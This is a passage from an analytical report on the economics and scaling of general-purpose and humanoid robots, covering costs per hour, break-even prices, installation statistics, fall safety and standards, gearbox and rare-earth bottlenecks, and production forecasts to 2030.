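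cost of help per robot-hour = interventions per hour × hours of help each time × helper's hourly wage

If each intervention takes six minutes of a person's time at $25 an hour, one intervention an hour costs $2.50 and five cost $12.50. At one an hour per robot, a supervisor could in theory look after ten robots, but would be busy the whole time, and a robot that stopped while the supervisor was helping another would have to wait. For one person to supervise ten robots in practice, each robot would have to need help well under once an hour.

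Some problems also need a person on site. Brooks notes that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 per visit for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A factory could hire remote operators in a low-wage country, but they couldn't pick up a part that had fallen behind a machine.

On an assembly line, the lost production can cost much more than the help. Li points out that the robots work in a system with dozens of people, so one malfunction can disrupt the whole line. If a two-minute stop leaves 30 workers idle at $25 an hour, it costs:

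30 × $25 × 2 ÷ 60 = $25

One such stop an hour would cost as much as paying a person to do the robot's job, so success rates that look similar can have very different economic results. A robot that loads one part a minute with 98% success fails more than once an hour, whereas AgiBot's robots had one reported intervention in about 510 robot-hours.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Consider a robot that costs $50,000 and works 4,000 hours a year, or about two shifts a day, for three years. Upkeep costs $10,000 a year, and one supervisor on $25 an hour looks after ten robots. Each hour of work then costs:

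purchase: $50,000 ÷ 12,000 hours = $4.17

upkeep: $10,000 ÷ 4,000 hours = $2.50

supervision: $25 ÷ 10 robots = $2.50

total = about $9.20

If the robot works at half human speed, it takes two hours to do an hour of a person's work, so the cost doubles to about $18.30. If it also needs so much help that a supervisor can manage only two robots, the cost rises to about $38.30.

| Robots per supervisor | Human speed | Half human speed | 40% of human speed, as at ZhaoFeng |
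|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $7.90 | $15.80 | $19.80 |
| 10 | $9.20 | $18.30 | $22.90 |
| 2 | $19.20 | $38.30 | $47.90 |

These costs are far above Todd's long-run estimate of under $1 an hour, mainly because he assumes a much cheaper robot that needs no supervisor.

The example may still be too optimistic about how many hours a robot works. If it worked only 1,250 hours a year, about as many as Figure's robots worked in their whole trial, an hour of work at human speed would cost $23.80. Durability matters just as much. A $50,000 robot that lasted only 1,250 hours would cost $40 an hour before upkeep or supervision.

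The example also leaves out the cost of installation. Suppose three engineers, each costing $10,000 a month, spend four months setting up a workstation. Their $120,000 cost adds $10 to each hour of robot work if only one robot uses the setup, but $1 if ten robots do. AgiBot's later workstations take only one to two weeks to set up, which suggests that factories with many identical workstations will benefit first.

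### When a robot pays for itself

Two robots that each work at half human speed do one person's work. If they need one full-time supervisor between them, they save no labour and aren't worth buying at any price. Robots save labour only if the number per supervisor, multiplied by their speed relative to a person, is greater than one.

Beyond that point, the result depends on wages. American labourers earn up to about $26 an hour by Todd's figures, while factory workers in China earn very roughly $6. Assume $25 and $6, with supervisors on the same wage as workers, and upkeep that costs 20% of the purchase price each year. The highest price at which a robot breaks even over its 12,000 hours is:

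break-even price = (wage × relative speed − wage ÷ robots per supervisor) ÷ (1/12,000 + 0.2/4,000)

| Speed and supervision | Break-even price in the United States | Break-even price in China |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, ten robots per supervisor | $169,000 | $40,500 |
| Half human speed, ten per supervisor | $75,000 | $18,000 |
| 40% of human speed, ten per supervisor | $56,000 | $13,500 |
| Human speed, two per supervisor | $94,000 | $22,500 |
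| Half human speed, two per supervisor | None | None |

Benefits and payroll taxes would raise these prices somewhat. But most buyers will want their money back in less than three years, which lowers what they will pay.

Current robots sell for prices both above and below this range. Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?* puts the price of the Walker S2, an industrial humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, at more than $240,000, which is too expensive for either country even if it worked at human speed. Unitree's G1 starts at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000), according to Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. It would be cheap enough for both countries if it could work 4,000 hours a year, but its motors need long breaks to cool.

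In the United States, a $50,000 robot would be worth buying without a subsidy if it worked at half human speed and one person could supervise ten robots. It would save about $30,000 a year after upkeep and supervision, and pay for itself in 20 months. AgiBot's results suggest that robots can already be this reliable on a well-prepared task, though nobody has shown it across many different jobs.

The same robot would lose money in China, where half an hour of a worker's time is worth only $3. Chinese factories that buy slow humanoids today must therefore have another reason, such as subsidies, training data or worry about future labour shortages. To pay for themselves in ordinary factory work there, robots would have to work at roughly human speed and cost under $40,000, or work at half human speed and cost under $18,000. Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid to cost less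 than $17,000 by 2030, which would make $40,000 a realistic selling price. Half-speed robots would still be hard to sell profitably, since $18,000 would barely cover the parts.

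## Whether the robots that spread will be humanoid

A factory that can't justify buying a slow humanoid can often buy a simpler machine. At ZhaoFeng, a humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to do the kind of loading job that conventional arms can do in 10. In 2025, factories worldwide installed about 38 industrial robots for every humanoid that manufacturers built. General-purpose robots may therefore spread mainly as arms with better software or as wheeled machines with arms. Humanoid sales would then be a poor guide to how many general-purpose robots are in use.

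### The robots that factories already buy

Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). IFR reports that installations rose 11% in 2025, to just over 600,000.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | Up 20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | Up 12% |
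| Japan | 36,219 | Down 19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | Down 1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | Down 8% |
| India | Almost 10,500 | Up 15% |

China's share of the world total rose from 54% to 59%. The rest of the world installed about 247,000 robots in each year, so nearly all the growth came from China. The main buyers in China were electronics companies (96,400 robots), carmakers (78,900), and metal and machinery companies (78,700), according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

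Denain and Rivière estimate that yearly production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years. Growth has recently been slower by IFR's count. Installations in 2024 were 2% below the 2022 record, and in 2025 they were only about 9% above it. At the pace of those three years, installations would take about 25 years to double.

IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives a record world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, but IFR's earlier figure for 2024 was 177. The number of robots rose, so IFR has probably raised its estimate of the number of workers. The earlier figures for 2024 implied about 260 million manufacturing workers, while five million robots at the new density imply about 330 million.

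Warehouses mostly use robots on wheels. According to IFR, suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, up 21%. That is about 17 for every full-size humanoid in the same survey. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Most of its robots are wheeled machines that carry shelves or carts to people, who pick the items.

### Forecasts for industrial robots

IFR expects installations to grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. It expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year. IFR's forecasts have been much more accurate than those for humanoids, as one would expect in a mature market. In 2025 it predicted 575,000 installations for that year, about 4% too few.

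At the same growth rate, factories would install about 860,000 robots in 2030. Adding the installations from 2026 to 2030 to today's 5 million robots gives 8.8 million, but if factories retire 200,000 to 400,000 a year, 7 to 8 million would be in use at the end of 2030. If the trend continued to 2040, which is much more speculative, factories would install about 1.7 million robots that year and, if each lasts twelve years, have about 15 million in use.

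Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, which would mean that humanoids outsell industrial robots within four years. Interact Analysis forecasts only 700,000 humanoid shipments in 2035, well below the roughly 1.2 million industrial robots expected that year.

### New software for old arms

Learned control could make some industrial robots general-purpose without giving them new bodies. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test used industrial arms, and Generalist needed only about an hour of robot data to teach its model a short task. If a fifth of the arms now in factories could switch between jobs this way, the world would have 1 million general-purpose robots, enough for industrial use.

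A fifth is probably too many. Most installed arms are already used for a specific task, and a car plant gains little from a welding arm that can also do unrelated work. An old arm would also need cameras, a gripper and often a new controller, because a controller designed to run stored programs may not accept a stream of new commands from an outside computer. And an arm bolted to the floor can work only on objects within its reach.

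New arms are a better prospect. IFR says easier programming is already opening automation to new kinds of customers. If one in ten of the arms installed from 2027 to 2030 used learned control for varied work, that would add about 310,000 general-purpose robots that humanoid forecasts leave out. That is five times the number of humanoids delivered by September 2026.

### Why build a robot like a person?

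The usual argument for humanoids is that workplaces are designed for people. The trade magazine Industrial Automation India says a human-shaped robot can use the same aisles, shelves, tools and stairs, so a company doesn't have to redesign its factory. Brooks reproduces a slide from his 1998 talk and says humanoid companies claim pretty much the same thing today.

The argument supports arms and hands more than legs. Brooks points out that many machines have foot pedals, and legs are useful on stairs and ladders. But most factories and warehouses have flat floors, because people there already move goods on carts and forklifts.

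Another argument is that one product for many tasks can sell in much larger numbers than a specialised machine, and so become cheaper. With Todd's learning rate of 20%, a humanoid that starts at three times the price of a specialised machine needs about five more doublings of production to match it:

0.8⁵ = about 0.33

That is roughly 30 times the volume. At present arms have the advantage in volume, and they get cheaper too.

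Cotra gives a reason to expect general machines to eventually become more common than specialized ones. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with different methods, but AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing together when companies trained it on very broad data. She expects AI to learn the harder physical tasks in the same way. If she is right, the software will be general, but it could run on many kinds of body.

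The human shape may also help with training, since a robot with human-like arms and hands can more directly copy movements from videos of people. This advantage seems real but limited. π0.7 learned partly from such videos, even though all its robots have two-jaw grippers. A robot with two arms on a wheeled base would also keep nearly all the benefit, because most manual skill is in the arms and hands.

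### Moving boxes between two stations

Lee argues that a humanoid doesn't make sense for most tasks, because a simpler robot can do 90% of the work and is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair. A person can set the box of parts next to the robot so that it doesn't have to walk.

Suppose a factory has to move 60 boxes an hour between two stations 20 metres apart. Carrying them by hand keeps one person busy the whole time, at $25 an hour. A conveyor costs $30,000 to install and $2,000 a year to maintain, and runs 4,000 hours a year for three years. Someone still has to lift each box on and off, which takes ten seconds per box, or ten minutes an hour. The humanoid is the $50,000 robot from the earlier cost example, with one supervisor for ten robots. A wheeled robot with two arms works the same way, but is assumed to cost a fifth less to buy and maintain because it has no legs.

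| Method | Equipment and upkeep per hour | Human labour per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person carries the boxes | None | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Conveyor, with a person at each end when needed | $3.00 | $4.17 | About $7.20 |
| Wheeled robot with two arms, at human speed | $5.33 | $2.50 | About $7.80 |
| One humanoid at human speed | $6.67 | $2.50 | About $9.20 |
| Two humanoids at half human speed | $13.33 | $5.00 | About $18.30 |

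At these illustrative prices, the conveyor is cheapest only if the stations stay where they are. If the factory rearranges its floor and scraps the conveyor within about 20 months, a humanoid working at human speed would have been cheaper, because it can move to another job. If humanoids work at half human speed, the conveyor becomes cheaper than they are in less than seven months.

Lee's solution also requires a person nearby who has other work to do. If the factory has to employ someone for the whole night shift to lift boxes for ten minutes an hour, the conveyor costs $28 an hour and even the slow humanoids are cheaper. The problem is worse where work is scattered. Lee's examples are mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces, where a robot might do 99% of a task but someone would have to be there for the last 1%. He uses them to argue that AI will need people for a long time, but a robot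 that can do the whole job would also be worth most in these places.

None of this is a reason to prefer legs to wheels. On a flat floor, a wheeled robot is as flexible as a humanoid and should break down less often because it has fewer moving parts. In the earlier example of wear, a humanoid with 80 joints stopped every 625 hours, whereas a wheeled robot with 20 equally durable moving parts would stop every 2,500 hours.

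At GXO's warehouse in Georgia, the humanoid Digit lifts totes from wheeled robots onto a conveyor. Digit has taken over the small job that Lee would leave to a person, but the simpler machines still do most of the moving.

Humanoids could still be the robots that spread if they became as cheap and reliable as other machines. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says they will have to match conventional automation on cycle time, energy use and maintenance cost. In September 2026 IFR still listed the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry, as an obstacle.

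### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. This is safe for a welding arm because brakes hold its joints and its base is bolted down. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power stops these corrections, and the robot can fall on the person who pressed the button. Locking the joints wouldn't reliably prevent this, since a robot stopped mid-stride would still topple.

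Brooks faced a simpler version of this problem at Rethink Robotics, whose robots had arms that could drop onto someone when the power was cut. His engineers designed a circuit that used the current generated by the falling arm's motors to slow the arm. He thinks something similar might be possible for a falling humanoid, but someone has to invent it first.

The motors can also make a fall more dangerous. Brooks says that people walk on springy legs that store energy in their tendons, while today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with bursts of power from electric motors. If a robot falls anyway, that energy can send a metal leg swinging. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

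Small humanoids feel much safer, but that is a poor guide to large ones. If engineers double a robot's height, width and depth, its mass rises by a factor of 2³, or eight. Brooks concludes that the motors must put in eight times as much energy, and perhaps more, because a heavier robot needs proportionally thicker legs. (In January 2026 he described the danger as rising with the cube of the robot's weight, but his derivation uses the cube of its length.)

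For a simple fall from standing, eight is too low, because the larger robot's mass also falls twice as far:

energy = mass × 9.8 × height of the centre of mass

An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up releases about 700 joules when it falls over, as much as a 20 kg weight dropped from 3.6 metres. An exact half-size copy weighs 10 kg, has its centre of mass at 0.45 metres and releases about 44 joules, a sixteenth as much.

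Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that makers knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is weak evidence of safety because so few large humanoids work near people. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself, which should reduce the area in which it can hit someone.

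### The missing safety standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Mint reports that ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

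ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. It applies only in workplaces that the public can't freely enter. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, which seems to rule out a humanoid that someone steers by remote control. A second part, on fitting the robots safely into particular applications, will follow.

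Robots in homes, shops and other places outside industry come under a different standard, ISO 13482. ISO's new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in its final approval stage in mid-2026 and includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people.

Until the industrial standard appears, cautious companies will probably keep walking robots behind barriers. Barriers remove much of the reason to buy a humanoid because, as Brooks points out, a company that can keep people out of the area could build a special-purpose machine instead. He doesn't expect anyone to certify humanoids for areas shared with people until someone invents a safer way of walking, and publishing a standard won't by itself produce one.

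A wide wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids the problem because it stays upright without power. Wheels are also cheaper and suit flat floors, so most general-purpose robots in productive work in 2030 will probably be arms or wheeled machines. Legs have a better chance by 2040, especially if robots move into homes with stairs.

### When a humanoid has wheels

Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change. He predicts that the robots will first get two wheels instead of feet, and later perhaps more. Some will have one arm or three, grippers or suction cups instead of hands, and sensors that work in the dark or point at the floor from between the legs. He thinks people will still call them humanoids, just as "self-driving car" now includes taxis that get help from remote staff. In September 2025, he predicted that this would happen within 15 years. His own company makes wheeled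 robots, so the change would suit him commercially, but it has clearly begun. Hexagon's AEON and AgiBot's Genie G2 both move on wheels, and the G2 has the best published reliability figures.

China's industry ministry has drafted a plan that proposes at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The plan defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that can perform complex tasks autonomously. This definition doesn't mention legs, so it leaves room for humanoids without them. The word "autonomously" is much more restrictive, and a strict reading could exclude many of the robots that companies now sell as humanoids.

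A looser definition of "humanoid" could quickly raise the count without adding any robots. If suppliers had put arms and a head on a tenth of the transport and logistics robots they sold in 2025, and called them humanoids, they would have added nearly 12,000 to a world total of about 16,000. Roland Berger's forecast of 10 million humanoid shipments in 2035 could come true partly in this way, even if Brooks is right in expecting today's designs to be long gone by 2040.

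## How fast factories and parts could be scaled up

Companies have to build useful robots of any shape in factories, out of motors, gears and sensors, and that takes time even if buyers will pay almost anything. In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, which would cause a demand shock, meaning a sudden and very large rise in demand. They estimate how many robots a year the world could be making about three years later.

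Denain and Rivière use two methods. First, they look at how fast robot production is growing now and how fast other industries grew after a demand shock. Second, they work through what a robot maker needs, from buildings to gearboxes, to find what would run out first. In both, they assume that human engineers, managers and workers run everything, without AI directing the expansion. They also mostly set aside robots that help to build more robots, because that would matter only once many capable robots were already at work.

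### Why humanoid output may not keep doubling every six months

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09-fold |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22-fold |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29-fold |

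If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that number. It is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and that kind of demand can run out. For example, AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), but the number of theme parks is limited.

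They still count the trend as some evidence, because makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines and could grow quickly once they do. They put more trust in the figures for four-legged robots, which customers buy for inspection and security work. Chinese makers sell a basic model for about $1,600, more than 90% less than Boston Dynamics' machines.

Growth in humanoid shipments may already be slowing. Counterpoint's figures imply about 11,000 shipments per quarter in the first half of 2026 and 16,000 in the third quarter. That is a rise of 45% in roughly four and a half months, or a doubling about every eight months. Data from only three quarters can't establish a trend, but a slowdown would match what Denain and Rivière expected.

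### How fast production grew in earlier emergencies

The study compares yearly growth before and after six demand shocks. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
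| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière give a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and needed four years, even with government funding. Drone production began in workshops rather than factories and passed 2 million a year, so production of simple machines can sometimes be scaled up before new factories are built.

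To apply the range to humanoids, they assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches 200,000 a year and the demand shock arrives. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.52-fold a year. Three years later, output would be:

slow case: 2.52 × 1.4 = 3.53-fold a year; 200,000 × 3.53³ = 8.8 million a year

fast case: 2.52 × 2.2 = 5.54-fold a year; 200,000 × 5.54³ = 34 million a year

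They give the range as 10 to 30 million. The starting point is reasonable if sales keep growing at close to their present pace, since third-quarter shipments would only have to double about every ten months to reach it. If Goldman Sachs' forecast of 76,000 shipments in 2027 is right, the industry will fall well short.

The fast case is harder to accept because it assumes faster growth than any of the six precedents, including those in which governments took over whole industries. It multiplies a wartime acceleration by a growth rate that was already unusually high. The best argument for expecting growth faster than the precedents is that a robot that could replace most manual workers would attract far more money than fighter planes did. But companies can't order a rival's factory to change its product, as wartime governments could.

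### Building the factories

Denain and Rivière think a company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in China in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so converting an old one is quicker. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full conversion in the United States would take six to ten months, and cite a Ford plant in Louisville that changed from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

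Tesla's line in Fremont fits that range. The plant made the Model S and Model X until spring 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Optimus, al via la produzione a Fremont ma niente vendite*, and the first production-quality robots came off the line by October. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Tesla needed only 46 days to strip out the old car lines. But Musk expects to need at least another year to reach full output, so the plant would reach its planned rate about 18 months after making the last of those cars. Construction times that end with the first finished product therefore leave out much of the time it takes to reach full output.

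To estimate how much factory space robots need, the study uses Agility's RoboFab in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of the target:

6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet = about 0.09 robots per square foot a year

10 million robots ÷ 0.09 = about 110 million square feet

One estimate is that making 10 million robots a year would take 110 million square feet of factory space, comparable to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000 people. These numbers depend on a production target that RoboFab is nowhere near meeting. It makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and at 500 a year per 70,000 square feet, making 10 million would take nearly thirteen times the estimated space. The staffing estimate also looks low,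 because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean almost 800,000 people across 110 million square feet. Even that is well under 1% of the world's manufacturing workers, so a shortage of people seems unlikely to stop expansion to this scale.

### Why gearboxes run out first

Most of a robot's parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries. A million robots with the 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery that Tesla planned in 2022 would use about 0.1% of a year's battery production. The parts nearest to running out are reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them, and the study's example robot uses three kinds. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs,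 cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave gears fit into wrists and fingers.

3 million planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids

2 million cycloidal reducers a year ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 humanoids

12 million strain wave gears a year ÷ 12 per robot = 1 million humanoids

A robot needs all three kinds, so the lowest limit applies, which is 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times humanoid output in 2025 but only about eight times the rate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. If nobody expanded supply, makers would reach the limit in about two years at the current pace of growth. The true limit is lower, because each calculation assumes that humanoids get the world's entire output, leaving none for industrial arms or other machines.

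If Optimus needed as many planetary reducers as the study's example, Tesla's planned Fremont line would use 6 million a year at full speed. That is twice what the world makes, so Tesla will evidently have to create much of its own supply. Musk has named custom gears as one of the robot's difficulties. Vedomosti reports that Toyota is introducing 400,000 humanoids in its plants, but the number is probably a mistake, since at the same number per robot they would take four-fifths of the world's annual output of planetary reducers.

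More reducers wouldn't remove the limit for long, because other parts come next.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million |
| Torque sensors, precise position sensors | 1.25 million each |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws, ball screws | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
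| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Building 10 million humanoids a year would require 20 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers, eight times as many torque sensors and more than twice as many servo motors. Denain and Rivière think the estimates for parts other than reducers are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about them.

#### What better hands would cost

The robot in these calculations has simple hands. Denain and Rivière say that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. If each actuator needed a strain wave gear, a robot with 100 in its hands would need 112 instead of 12:

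12 million ÷ 112 = about 107,000 humanoids a year

Fifty reducers per hand may be too many, since the hand Tesla announced in 2024 has 22 independent movements. With 25 per hand, the robot would need slightly more than three times as many reducers as the simple design, which fits the study's own estimate better, and the limit would be about 194,000. Either way, dexterous hands would put the limit well below 500,000. Finger joints also need much smaller gears than other joints, so existing suppliers may not be able to make them on their current machines.

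This matters less if the robots that sell are for warehouses and light factory work. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays about a fully automated economy, estimates that only a third of the tasks such an economy needs, including those in heavy industry and construction, require movement and manual dexterity. It also points out that people farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. Those people have human brains, so the example shows what simple robot hands could do with very good software.

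#### How quickly suppliers could expand

Reducers have to be made precisely, but to tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres for computer chips, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already taking business from the established Japanese ones by accepting lower profits and building near their customers. Based on existing expansion plans, Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. That would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, so even without a demand shock, the supply of reducers shouldn't keep humanoid production below Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million in 2030.

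They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with a demand shock, which would support 5 to 15 million humanoids. A 30-fold increase in three years requires 3.1-fold growth each year. That rate has wartime precedent, since American tank production grew faster and American fighter production only slightly more slowly.

### Possible output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's final estimates are yearly rates at the end of 2030. They assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 then goes into building capacity, which leaves about two years of fast growth.

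| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | Over 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid estimates are lower than the 10 to 30 million suggested by historical growth because they account for how fast factories and the supply of reducers could be scaled up. Reaching more than 15 million would probably require simple designs without dexterous hands.

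The upper plausible figures for humanoids and four-legged robots can't both be reached, because there wouldn't be enough planetary reducers. The study's limits imply four reducers for each four-legged robot, so 15 million four-legged robots and 10 million humanoids would together need 120 million. A 30-fold increase in supply would provide only 90 million. If humanoids were much more useful, their makers would presumably outbid the makers of four-legged robots for reducers, but the study contains no explanation of how it divides the supply.

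The number of robots in use would also lag behind. If annual output grew at a steady percentage rate from 200,000, makers would build 2 to 3 million humanoids over the three years in the clearly achievable case, and 4.5 to 7.5 million in the plausible one. The slow start in 2028 would make both totals somewhat smaller. So a demand shock at the end of 2027 would bring industrial use by 2030 but leave the world far short of 100 million humanoids. A shock that early looks unlikely, because the best robots in late 2026 can reliably do only a few short tasks.

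### Why Todd's billion is a hundred times higher

Todd thinks that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year in under five years. Part of the gap comes from the extra time. If output kept growing at the rates in the historical calculation for five years instead of three, it would reach:

slow case: 200,000 × 3.53⁵ = about 110 million a year

fast case: 200,000 × 5.54⁵ = about 1 billion a year

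Todd's figure therefore needs the fast case, which already exceeds the wartime precedents, to continue for five years.

Todd also measures capacity by weight, which gives about nine robots for every car. Measuring by floor space gives about one. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière expect RoboFab to make 0.09 humanoids in the same space. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate. This could be too pessimistic, since RoboFab is a small plant with little automation. Fremont will be a good test, because Tesla plans to make a million robots a year there in space where it used to build two car models.

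Making a billion humanoids a year would also require 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times present output. To reach that output within five years, production would have to grow about 4.6-fold every year, as fast as American synthetic rubber production grew in wartime. Batteries would be a problem too, since a billion robots at 2.3 kilowatt-hours each would need more battery capacity than the world now makes in a year.

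For human-managed industry, about 100 million robots a year after five years seems a better upper estimate than a billion. It is close to both the slow historical case and the floor-space calculation. There would be enough reducers only if suppliers kept increasing output for two more years at nearly the fastest rate that Denain and Rivière consider plausible.

#### What AI and robot labour could add

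Todd expects a two- to tenfold speed-up from superintelligence, which would be enough to close the gap. AI managers might redesign a robot to use fewer reducers, find substitute suppliers, or get a new production line working in weeks instead of a year. Nobody has tested this, and Denain and Rivière's study isn't evidence against it, because they assume human managers throughout.

Robot labour would probably help less at the start. Scaling up their staffing estimate a hundredfold gives 4 to 12 million workers to build a billion robots a year, at most a few per cent of the world's manufacturing workforce. Suppliers would need many more workers, but people could fill most of those jobs. Robots would help mainly by working through the night and, later, by letting growth continue after human workers ran short.

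*The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy where robots and AI do all the work from the first day. It uses American data on what each of 71 industries buys from the others, and assumes production methods and living standards stay as they are today. With all equipment running day and night, the modeled economy has 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Energy production takes 2.4 years to double, or about four years with realistic construction delays, and the next doubling is much faster.

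Converting existing factories and buildings saves a few months at most in this model. Most of them make things people still need, and much of the rest is housing and other property that is little use for making machines. This is evidence against relying on conversion to expand the whole economy, but weaker evidence against relying on it for robots alone, because car plants are among the most suitable buildings to convert. The model's robot totals also cover only what its growing industries need, so industry could make more. Even so, full automation in the model takes about eight years to produce the stock of robots that Todd's converted factories could make in one.

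### Magnets, export licences and China

Denain and Rivière's list of scarce parts includes servo motors but not the magnets inside them. The strongest magnets contain metals called rare earths, and China refines more than 90% of these metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, are critical for high-performance magnets. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a separate licence for each sale of these two and five other rare earths.

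In October 2025 China announced wider controls covering five more rare earths and some foreign products containing Chinese material. It suspended them a month later under a trade truce with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The suspension never covered the licences for dysprosium and terbium, which remain in force.

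China has suspended until 27 January a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, along with stricter checks on graphite. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical* (2026) reports that Washington announced a 20% tariff on China the same week the suspension was extended, while the two governments were still negotiating a longer truce.

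Rare-earth trade hasn't returned to normal even during the truce. Channel 24's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026) cites customs data showing that China's rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average. The figure covers all rare earths, so exports of magnet metals may have held up better or worse. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* lists the limited supply of Chinese magnets among Optimus's unsolved problems.

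Tighter Chinese controls on magnet exports would reduce American robot production far more than world production. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and they can buy magnets at home. They also have the shortest construction times and the nearest gearbox suppliers. Most of the first few million robots built after a demand shock would therefore probably come from China. An American build-up on the scale Tesla plans would depend on Chinese export licences or on new magnet plants elsewhere.

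The same concentration weakens Shulman's argument that a country which banned robot factories would lose out to others. The United Arab Emirates could welcome such factories and still be unable to fill them without Chinese parts. The Chinese government could slow a worldwide build-up almost on its own for at least a few years.

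## What AI systems would need to run without people

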